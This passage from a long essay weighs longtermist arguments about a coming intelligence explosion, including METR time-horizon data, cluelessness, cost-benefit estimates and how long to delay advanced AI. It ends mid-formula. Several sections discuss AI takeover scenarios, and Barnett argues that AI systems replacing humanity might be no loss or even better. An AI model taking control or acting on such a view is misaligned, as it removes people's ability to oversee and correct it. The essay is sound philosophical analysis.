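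He favours preparing anyway, and supports a moratorium on superintelligence. He still considers an explosion credible, and faster AI research could be dangerous even without one. If research ran ten times as fast, companies would make a decade of progress every year, and safety research and legislation might not keep pace. A company three months ahead of its rival would have the equivalent of a 30-month lead today. The public would have little chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrived. A misaligned system could also corrupt all its successors.

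(Ord reserves "explosion" for growth that keeps accelerating. Under the broader definition used in earlier sections, a tenfold speed-up of AI research by AI would already be an intelligence explosion.)

Other economic models are more favourable to a singularity. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include the effect of economic growth, since higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Ord's point about generation time suggests that real growth would fall short of a singularity, but it doesn't show that growth would be slow in the years before. The assumption that AI can do all software research matters more, and the simulation can't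 predict when that will be true.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, notes that people define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. Introducing a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, it says that capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and asks whether to expect an acceleration, so rapid progress is not yet evidence of an explosion.

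The organisation's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time, counted by how long a skilled person would take. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), a May issue of the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists the progress:

| Year | Model | Approximate time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
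| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled more than ten times in about four years, or once every four or five months. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse used a doubling time of seven months and estimated that AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years. A working month is about 170 hours, which is fewer than four doublings from 12 hours. At the faster rate, AI would reach that horizon in about a year and a half. Import AI also reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the same organisation, thought a horizon of 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable.

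This is the best available evidence that the period is near. It also partly answers Thorstad's complaint that nobody had found a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. But the organisation said in May 2026 that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, so the trend is least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most. A deeper problem, raised by Ord, is that the tasks are routine professional work on a computer, and a system could do them perfectly for any length of time while being poor at learning on the job or having original ideas. A longer horizon also doesn't mean that each round of AI development takes less time.

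According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that its AI model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before an early version of its coding tool came out, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. This is direct evidence that AI is helping to build AI, but research involves more than writing code. Suppose coding took up half of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast. Research as a whole would then be less than 1.8 times as fast, even if all the extra code was useful. As long as AI can't do a large share of the work, the speed-up will stay modest however much code it writes.

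No such figure can prove that an explosion has started. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity. Reaching one depends on the whole future course of growth, so a few months of data can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. Thorstad used similar reasoning against Chalmers, but it also applies to anyone who infers from a slow year that no explosion is coming. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether rounds of development are getting shorter.

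Forecasters disagree widely about dates. In February 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was mid-2030, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. By late July 2026, the median had moved to October 2032, although AI had improved quickly in the meantime. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. Someone this uncertain can't plan for a single date. Ord compares them to the mayor of a town near a volcano when some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect one in ten years. The mayor needs an evacuation plan now, but should also start building defences that take years to finish.

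### What an early or fast explosion does to leverage

If the period begins sooner, our influence is more likely to last until then, but we have less time to finish anything. Suppose a reform takes five years to put in place and then has a 1% chance of disappearing each year. The next table uses the same approximation as before to show the chance that the reform is in place and still working when the period begins.

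| Yearly chance that the period begins | Five-year reform | One-year reform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 48% | 50% |
| 5% | 64% | 79% |
| 20% | 31% | 76% |

The five-year reform does best when the yearly chance is moderate. At 20%, the period usually begins before the reform is ready. Evidence for an earlier date, such as the faster growth in time horizons, raises the leverage of quick projects but can lower the leverage of slow ones. Slow projects may still be worth starting. Ord thinks the risk of AI arriving first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, which matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one.

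A faster explosion would leave people less time to respond once it has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the past century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions would also struggle to keep up. The US Food and Drug Administration must give 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and it held the meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results. During a tenfold acceleration, technology would change as much in a month as it now does in about ten. AI advisers could help, but people would still need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

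Preparation therefore matters more if the explosion is faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building AI tools for negotiation and forecasting in advance, and removing rules that would make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. If Ord is right that a minimum generation time will slow the process, people will be able to do more during the explosion, when they will know more about the AI systems involved. That would reduce the advantage of acting beforehand, though it could make the whole period easier to influence.

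### Whether the argument needs an explosion

The inflection-point argument requires a short period in the near future when people make lasting choices. It doesn't require AI capabilities to follow any particular growth curve. For example, AI systems could enforce a constitution permanently whether engineers took two or twenty years to develop them.

A century of technological progress could happen in a decade even without an intelligence explosion. In the conservative scenario, AI capabilities grow no faster after parity than they did before, but technological progress speeds up because so many AIs are doing research. Governments would still have to make decisions about new weapons and the ownership of space at ten times the usual speed.

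An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the argument depends on an intelligence explosion. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an explosion in the next 20 years and a 50% chance of rapid AI progress without one. Suppose also that people would make lasting choices in 30% of the first cases and 10% of the second. The total chance of lasting choices is then 11%. Someone who thinks an explosion is impossible, and expects rapid progress in those cases instead, would put the chance at 7%, which is a little over a third lower.

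Slower progress weakens the claim that this period is decisive. If the change takes 50 years, rivals have time to catch up with whoever is ahead, and voters have time to reverse mistakes before AI can make them permanent. The people alive in the middle of the change may also have more leverage than we do, because they will have seen what the technology can do. Anyone who relies on the weaker claim therefore needs evidence that particular decisions, such as who may own the largest data centres, will be hard to undo even when nobody has to rush them.

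## Whether we can tell which outcome to aim for

Both arguments assume that we know which changes would be improvements. If we were as likely to make things worse as better, influence over a decisive event would have no expected value, and our mistakes would last as long as our successes.

People who worry about an intelligence explosion are usually most confident that AI systems taking control from humanity would be a disaster for the far future. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has criticised the usual case for delaying AI, challenged that judgement in January 2026.

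### If something else takes our place

Barnett argued that if AI systems replaced humanity, they would probably build their own civilisation. A takeover would then be a "catastrophe of replacement" rather than the loss of all future value. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nobody to enjoy the future, but AI systems could settle other stars, and if they were conscious, enormous numbers of them might live well.

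Barnett accepts that killing everyone would be terrible for the people killed. He disputes the longtermist argument for delay, which holds that a takeover would destroy nearly everything of value in the future, so even a slight cut in the risk of one outweighs whatever people alive today would lose from delay. If a takeover would destroy only some of that value, or none, supporters of delay have to show that waiting would improve the distant future in a lasting and predictable way.

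MacAskill had already made a related point about extinction in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop intelligence, culture and technology in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. So preventing human extinction mainly affects who lives in our part of the universe, and only partly whether anyone does.

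If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that nobody replaces us. Preventing extinction is then worth 75% less than it first seemed, provided that the replacement would be as good as we are. MacAskill gives the same figure as an example. More generally, if *q* is the chance of a replacement and *x* is its value compared with ours, preventing extinction is worth (1 − *qx*) times the value of humanity's future. The next table uses a *q* of 75%.

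| Value of the replacement civilisation | Value of preventing human extinction |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100% of humanity's future |
| Half as good as ours | 62.5% |
| As good as ours | 25% |
| A third better than ours | 0 |
| Twice as good as ours | −50% |

Someone who works on extinction risk therefore has to believe that the future will be good and, on these figures, that whoever came after us would not be as much as a third better.

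The estimates behind the table are guesses. Complex animals have existed for more than 500 million years and have produced a technological civilisation only once, so a critic could reasonably give another species a lower chance of producing one. The discount also depends on the cause of extinction, since a virus that killed only people would leave other mammals to evolve, while a disaster that killed all life on Earth would leave only aliens to build another civilisation.

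A 75% discount makes little difference to which option is better when the future is vast. On the main estimate of the future's size, $100 spent on the Spaceguard asteroid survey would save 125 million lives instead of 500 million. On the restricted estimate, it would save 0.0125 lives instead of 0.05, which would make the survey half as good as bednets instead of twice as good.

Some people think that any civilisation is better than none, but that we can't predict or influence how good a civilisation will be. MacAskill argues that they cannot consistently call preventing an AI takeover a predictable benefit to the far future, because a civilisation would probably exist either way. Calling a takeover bad in the long run means judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason why we could make that judgement but not judge whether a future dominated by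 the United States would be better than one dominated by China. A critic might say that human civilisations would differ far less from one another than from an AI civilisation, but MacAskill replies that human-led futures probably also vary dramatically in value.

Barnett and MacAskill both hold that a takeover mostly changes who controls the future, but they draw opposite conclusions. Barnett concludes that preventing a takeover has no special urgency and that anyone who wants to slow AI down bears the burden of proof. MacAskill thinks that longtermists who worry about takeover already compare kinds of civilisation, so they should also try to influence which human values and institutions last.

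### Would an AI civilisation be worse?

Some people think AI systems will not be conscious. If they are right, a civilisation of AI systems might contain nothing of value. Greaves and MacAskill think there is reason to expect AI workers to have moral status, so they would count the welfare of such a population. Barnett notes that many effective altruists expect AI systems to be conscious.

Even a modest doubt about whether AI systems would be conscious matters when so much is at stake. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they would have no experiences, and that otherwise their civilisation would be as good as ours. On average it would be worth 70% of ours, so preventing a takeover would be worth 30% of humanity's future. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 100 lives per $100 spent on AI risk would fall to 30, which is still more than a thousand times better than bednets. Barnett's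 premise therefore defeats the longtermist case for preventing a takeover only if the two civilisations would be almost equally good, or the AI one would be better.

But a small change in the assumptions reverses the result. If conscious AI systems would live 1.5 times as well as people, perhaps because they never fell ill, the AI civilisation would be worth 105% of ours and preventing a takeover would do harm. Nobody has evidence that could show whether the right multiplier is 1 or 1.5.

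The other common reason for expecting an AI civilisation to be worse is that AI systems would not share human values. Barnett asks whose values these are, since people disagree, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how much the reasoning seems to favour one group. He thinks we know too little about the goals of future AI systems to assume they would produce less welfare than people.

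A takeover would be some evidence about the AI systems' goals. Systems that had killed or overpowered billions of people would have shown little concern for anyone in their way, which is a bad sign for the weaker members of their own civilisation. But humans have treated other animals in much the same way, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour us. Overall, the evidence suggests that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, but it isn't strong enough to settle how much worse.

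### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when we have no adequate grounds to say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates it with a story told by a priest in Passau, who said that his predecessor at the cathedral, Johann Kühberger, had as a boy saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. James Lenman argued in 2000 that this ignorance is a serious problem for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, because most of an action's consequences are impossible to foresee.

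In *Cluelessness*, Greaves answers Lenman by distinguishing simple cases from complex ones. Kühberger's case was simple because, like the shopper choosing between Tuesday and Wednesday, he had no reason to expect the unknown effects to favour either choice. He could therefore base his choice on the life in front of him.

In a complex case, according to the conditions quoted in *Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves*, we have some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action will tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Funding bednets is an example. Saving children's lives may increase the future population, or reduce it by changing how many children people have. It is even harder to say whether a larger population would be good. Private funding may also affect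 local politics in ways that are hard to assess.

Delaying AI looks like a complex case too. It would give safety researchers more time, but it might also let a less careful country or company catch up. Each possibility could have systematic effects, so we can't assume they cancel out.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, Lenman's objection may apply even to everyday choices. Longtermists face the difficulty either way, because decisions about AI are complex on Greaves's own account.

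### When probabilities are imprecise

An obvious answer, which Mogensen calls the Naïve Response, is to choose the action with the highest expected value. He thinks this assumes we know more than we do, because our evidence often doesn't justify any exact probability. A reasonable person might then have a set of probability functions instead of one, each a complete assignment of probabilities that the evidence allows.

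Such a person needs a new rule for making decisions. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, under which we should prefer one action to another only if the first has higher expected value on every function in the set. An action is permissible if no alternative beats it on all of them.

He applies this to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a seriously ill child's wish, while the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bednets, could save a young child's life for less. The Against Malaria Foundation clearly does more good if we count only near-term effects. But the indirect effects are far larger, and which charity has the better expected outcome may depend on which reasonable probability function we use. In that case, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either.

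When there are more than two options, the maximality rule can permit one that isn't best on any reasonable view. Suppose that on one reasonable view, delaying AI is worth 10, speeding it up is worth 0 and a compromise is worth 4. On another, delay is worth 0, speeding up 10 and the compromise 4. The rule permits the compromise because neither alternative beats it on both views. Mogensen also describes a liberal rule that permits only actions that are best on at least one reasonable view. That rule would exclude the compromise but still permit both delaying AI and speeding it up.

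Mogensen concludes that we lack a convincing decision theory that takes both the long term and our uncertainty seriously and still supports effective altruists' usual priorities. He presents this as a challenge they must face, without claiming that they can't meet it.

Greaves and MacAskill think we can tell which outcome to aim for. They take no position on whether imprecise probabilities are ever rational, but they deny that any plausible amount of imprecision undermines strong longtermism. In their view, no reasonable set of probability functions would include one on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. They admit this is less clear than the claim that nobody should adopt such a function as their single best estimate.

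Their example concerns how much good the work does, but cluelessness is more worrying when it concerns whether the work does good at all. An estimate of 0.001 lives is disappointing but still positive. If the work makes the future worse according to some reasonable function, then under the maximality rule we have no reason to prefer it to doing nothing, however large the benefits are on the other functions.

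Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This seems right if success means making AI systems do what their designers intend. But such success might not make the far future better, because a dictator could use a reliable AI system to stay in power. We also need to judge who is likely to control these systems and what they would do with them.

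### Considerations nobody has thought of

The most important consequences may be ones that haven't occurred to anyone. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of the benefits of bringing about the scientific and industrial revolutions sooner. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. We may be making similar mistakes.

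Greaves and MacAskill reply that this kind of ignorance, which philosophers call unawareness, doesn't require a new theory of decision-making. We can include a catchall possibility in our calculations for everything we haven't thought of. Thinking of a new possibility might change our estimates, but so might learning any ordinary fact, and a decision can be rational given what we know now. We also don't need to have thought of the best option, because their argument requires only one that is good enough.

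It is hard to decide what value to give the catchall. If we set it at zero, we assume that the unknown effects cancel out, but any other value requires evidence about possibilities we can't describe. The medieval reformers could have included a catchall too, and it would not have led them to support science.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, turns unawareness into an argument against any attempt to act for the good of everyone, everywhere and at all times:

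1. To prefer an action on those grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to weigh up all the consequences, would judge it better.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and we shouldn't force ourselves to make a best guess.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any action really is that coarse.
4. Therefore, we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other on those grounds.

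Not knowing how our actions will affect the whole universe doesn't mean that nothing matters. DiGiovanni points out that we can still value honesty and compassion, for example.

To illustrate the second step, suppose an action raises the chance of some lasting outcome by one in a million. Depending on which reasonable assumptions we make, that outcome is anywhere from 10^12 lives worse to 10^14 lives better than the alternative. The action's expected value is then between a loss of one million lives and a gain of 100 million. Many people would treat every value in that range as equally likely and act, since the average is a gain of nearly 50 million. DiGiovanni would say that nothing in the evidence justifies weighting the assumptions equally, so we should suspend judgement.

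MacAskill and others have suggested that effects we are unaware of cancel out because we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction is different from knowing that the two directions balance exactly. Discovering a new consideration should also change what we expect of the ones we haven't discovered, which breaks the symmetry between the two directions.

Another reply is that our best guesses are probably at least slightly better than chance. Good forecasters can predict near-term political events, so perhaps we should trust careful judgement about the long term too. But forecasters find out whether they were right, and nobody has had such feedback about the far future. DiGiovanni adds that the hypotheses we think of may be a biased sample, for instance because we notice the ones that interest us. He also says effective altruists have repeatedly discovered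 considerations that reversed their view of whether something was good.

Critics also object that the argument would undermine everyday decisions, which people make sensibly without foreseeing everything. DiGiovanni replies that everyday decisions usually involve familiar mechanisms and a record of past success. He would suspend judgement only when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

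Still, the conclusion is hard to accept. It implies that someone who cares impartially about everyone has no reason, on those grounds alone, to prefer preventing a nuclear war to starting one. Some philosophers treat such implications as proof that a premise is false. DiGiovanni answers that we can't simply see which action has the better total consequences, because that depends on adding them up. This is a fair reply, but his first premise is no more obvious than the judgment we would have to give up, that preventing the war is better. He says he feels relatively confused about both that premise and the rejection of best guesses.

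It also matters where the argument fails. If we may ignore the consequences about which we are clueless, we should arguably concentrate on near-term causes, whose effects we can assess. If we should always act on our best guess, longtermism still holds, but longtermists must take account of every strange consideration they can think of, not just the convenient ones.

### What a near inflection point changes

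We need to know whether our action will bring about the outcome we want and whether that outcome is really better. The first question is easier to answer when the inflection point is near. We can study today's companies, governments and technology to predict how a law on data centres will affect who controls advanced AI in ten years, but predicting the law's effect in a thousand years would mean guessing how dozens of generations will respond to it.

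Even if an intelligence explosion is near, telling which outcome to aim for is about as hard as it is in arguments about distant futures, because we still have to compare what might happen afterwards. Those futures may contain digital minds, settled galaxies and forms of government that nobody has tried.

Let *a* be the chance that an action moves the odds in the direction we intend, and *b* the chance that the outcome we intend is the better one. If mistakes do as much harm as successes do good, and the two chances are independent, the expected share of the intended benefit is (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). The numbers in the next table are invented.

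| Case | Chance of moving the odds as intended | Chance that the intended outcome is better | Share of the benefit left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distant effect, unclear aim | 55% | 60% | 2% |
| Near event, unclear aim | 80% | 60% | 12% |
| Near event, unclear aim, perfect control | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Near event, clear aim | 80% | 95% | 54% |

The near event multiplies the expected benefit by six, which favors the inflection-point argument. But even perfect control would leave only a fifth of the benefit when we are so unsure which outcome to aim for. The long-run trajectory argument faces both limited control and uncertainty about what to aim for.

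Nearly everyone would prefer a future in which people live well to one in which a cruel ruler tortures them for a million years. We are much less sure how to choose between two decent political systems, or between a human civilisation and an AI civilisation whose members live pleasant lives. The inflection-point argument is therefore strongest about the worst outcomes, though it can still be hard to tell whether a given law or donation makes them less likely.

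The trajectory argument does have one advantage. If reformers spread a mistaken moral view, later generations can notice the mistake and correct it, whereas after a lock-in they may not be able to. But later generations can also abandon good reforms, which makes lasting improvements difficult.

### Aims that need less knowledge

If we don't know which future is best, we could try to leave the choice to people who will know more. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future to aim for, a period he calls the long reflection. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for an imperfect state of society from which people are likely to reach a very good future. We can aim for a viatopia without describing that future first, as we would have to with a utopia.

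The case for waiting depends on how much better our successors will choose than we would. Suppose we have a 55% chance of picking the better of two lasting outcomes, and they will have an 80% chance. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that somebody imposes the worse outcome while the question stays open. Leaving the choice to our successors then gives a 72% chance of the better outcome, so waiting is worth the risk. If they will have only a 60% chance of choosing correctly, waiting gives 54%, and deciding now is slightly better.

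MacAskill expects people to keep learning about science and morality, but more time for thought doesn't guarantee better values. *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that if people can modify their own minds, their final beliefs may depend heavily on the first changes they choose. A society could therefore deliberate for centuries and only confirm the opinions it began with. Someone would also have to stop impatient groups from seizing power or settling space in the meantime, and anyone strong enough to do that could impose their own values.

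Preventing anyone from gaining that much power is a more definite aim. We don't need to know the best form of government to think that a single unaccountable ruler would probably be bad, especially if ruthless people are more likely to seize power. Dividing power also leaves more than one group able to point out a mistake. But rival powers may fight or neglect safety to stay ahead, while a single body might be able to prevent the development of weapons that could kill everyone. Someone who thinks extinction is the main danger could reasonably want more central control than someone who mainly fears tyranny.

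Keeping options open is therefore a contested aim, even though it sounds neutral. An open future includes the option to do terrible things. Someone who is confident that slavery is wrong would want to make its return impossible, and would not regret losing that option. A religious believer may feel the same about a future without their faith. People who expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness may not even want humanity to survive to make the choice. Saving money or paying for research doesn't avoid the disagreement, because both give our successors more power, and we have to expect them to use it well.

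We also have to decide whose options count. Supporters of delaying AI can reply to Barnett that our ignorance is a reason to wait, because people could hand control to AI systems later but could probably never take it back. This seems to be the best answer to his claim that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since it doesn't assume that an AI civilisation would be worse. It still assumes that people should make the choice, and that they would eventually give up control if they found good reason to. Delay also takes options away from people who will die before advanced AI can produce medicines that might have saved them.

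## How much longtermism each argument needs

People who might die while waiting for advanced AI, and people it might kill, have interests that count whether or not anyone cares about the far future. If an intelligence explosion comes within a few decades, most people now alive will be alive when it happens, and they may have enough reason to want it to go well.

### The case from present lives

The essayist Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that talk of the distant future is usually unnecessary. He cited Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that timeline, unaligned AI could kill any reader under about 50, along with everyone they know. Those readers don't need to care about the year 30,000 to want to prevent this.

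*Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda by longtermism researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, also states that people don't have to be longtermists to be concerned about the largest risks from AI. It describes the researchers' work on AI as complementary to their work on longtermism, but not reliant on it.

Whether present lives alone can justify spending on AI risk depends on what else the money could do. Suppose $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, which is Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI. With 8 billion people alive, this saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so they save about three times as many lives per dollar. If the $1 billion lowers the risk by ten times as much, the cost falls to $1,250 a life and work on AI saves more lives per dollar than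 bednets. The two are equal when $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 32,000.

Alexander's similar calculation implies nearly the same break-even point. He valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which good charities could save for about $30 million. He doubted that longtermists would ever ask for $30 million to achieve so little, because that much money could probably do far more.

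Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, below the 1% to 10% that experts tend to give, and supposed that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. In the next table, the risk varies, but $1 billion still removes 1% of it.

| Risk of an AI catastrophe | Reduction from $1 billion | Present lives saved | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.001 points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
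| 1% | 0.01 points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 5% | 0.05 points | 4 million | $250 |

Someone who accepts the experts' figures can therefore prefer AI safety to bednets for the sake of present people alone, but only if $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, an assumption no survey supports. Also counting 10^14 future lives, $1 billion matches bednets if it cuts the risk by only 1 in 400 million. If the actual reduction is between that and 1 in 32,000, the choice between AI safety and bednets depends on how much future people count.

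The comparison slightly overstates the case for AI safety, because bednets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If a saved child gains 60 years and an average person 40, the break-even point rises to about 0.005 percentage points.

It also assumes that the danger comes soon. If an AI catastrophe came in ninety years, hardly anyone alive today would live to see it. We could still care about our grandchildren without being longtermists, since Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as starting about a century from now. But MacAskill, replying to Alexander, worried that if AI progress slowed and the near-term danger no longer seemed high, people who had joined the cause because of that danger might leave. Longtermists would instead look for the next best way to help the future.

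### What governments already pay to save lives

Governments routinely pay far more than $4,000 to save a life. In 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million, with a range starting at about $7 million. Officials derive such figures from how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death, or how much extra they demand in wages to accept them.

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years would then be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car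 accident.

They propose a programme costing less than $400 billion over a decade. It would include monitoring waste water for new pathogens, developing better protective equipment, strengthening arms control and funding AI safety research. They assume that it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value the result as follows:

1. The programme saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation, because a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people.
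2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit comes ten years later, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the American years of life saved belong to people already alive, whose share is worth $517 billion.

On these figures the programme is worth its cost even if we count only the benefits to Americans alive today. The assumptions are mostly cautious. With the $11.8 million figure, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

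Their figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, however. They ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That would require removing about a twentieth of the risk they estimate.

Part of the case for preventing pandemics has better evidence than the case for AI safety research. Economists estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. The benefit of AI safety research can't be estimated this way because there is no similar record of past disasters.

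The programme looks much worse to a donor who counts everyone equally and could buy bednets instead. Cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Even a cut of 0.5 points costs $16,000 per life, four times as much as bednets. So a government can justify the programme by comparing it with road safety, but an impartial donor needs either longtermism or a much more cost-effective project within the programme. AI safety and governance might be that project. Shulman and Thornley put its cost at up to $10 billion for the decade, so it would match bednets if it cut the risk by 0.05 points.

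### Spending more than present people would choose

Shulman and Thornley think one common longtermist argument has implications too extreme for a democratic government to act on. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for even a tiny reduction in extinction risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to leave slightly dangerous fields, or keep people permanently in underground colonies so that they could rebuild civilisation. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would soon remove it from office.

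They argue that policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and additional measures often overlap with them, so they reduce risk by less. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but the second then cuts it by only 0.25.

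Even a small further reduction in risk can matter enormously to a longtermist. With 10^14 future lives at stake, a further 0.01 percentage points would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. The claim that little is lost by accepting cost-benefit analysis is therefore a weaker argument for it than the political one, which is that a policy voters will keep does more for the future than one they reject.

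The two outlooks also differ over which risks to reduce. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. Someone who wants to save present lives therefore has a strong reason to spend money on preventing nuclear war, while a longtermist with the same budget would probably move some of it to AI and pandemics.

The difference is clearest for refuges, bunkers where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. They would save hardly any of the people now alive but might save humanity. Shulman and Thornley would have governments spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion.

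There is some evidence that people have such concerns. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when respondents were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents didn't have to spend anything to agree, so their answers don't show how much anyone would pay.

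### How long to delay advanced AI

The disagreement is greatest over how fast to develop AI. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. But he concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

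Bostrom reached a different conclusion for people with a "person-affecting" view, who think our obligations are mainly to those who exist or will exist anyway. They want humanity to survive, but they also want present people to live long enough to benefit from new technology. They have to weigh present people's risk of dying in a catastrophe against their risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

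Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, judges the benefits and harms of delaying AI by their effects on people alive today, because he expects that AI systems that replaced humanity would build a civilisation of their own. He would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die during the delay who might have been saved by faster medical progress.

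His figure for deaths seems somewhat high. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year or 620 million in a decade. But both conclusions still hold with the lower figure, even if we count only people alive today. Ten percentage points of extinction risk amount to 800 million expected deaths, compared with 62 million deaths during a one-year delay. One percentage point amounts to 80 million, compared with 620 million during a ten-year delay.

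The next table shows how much a one-year delay must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. The last two rows assume that every year of the future is equally valuable and that the delay's only downside is the lost year.

| What we count | Reduction needed |
| --- | --- |
| Present lives, if AI would prevent every death | 0.8 percentage points |
| Present lives, if there is a 10% chance that AI would do so | 0.08 points |
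| A future of a million years | 0.0001 points |
| A future of a billion years | 0.0000001 points |

So even a future confined to a million years on Earth lowers the requirement by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

Barnett doubts that delay would reduce the risk much. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them. A commenter replied that people adapt to a technology more easily when it changes gradually, which is a reason not to accelerate it. Learning from accidents also requires survivors, so the history of ordinary technologies offers little evidence about an accident that could kill everyone.

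Bostrom returned to the interests of existing people more than twenty years after his first paper. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

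(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

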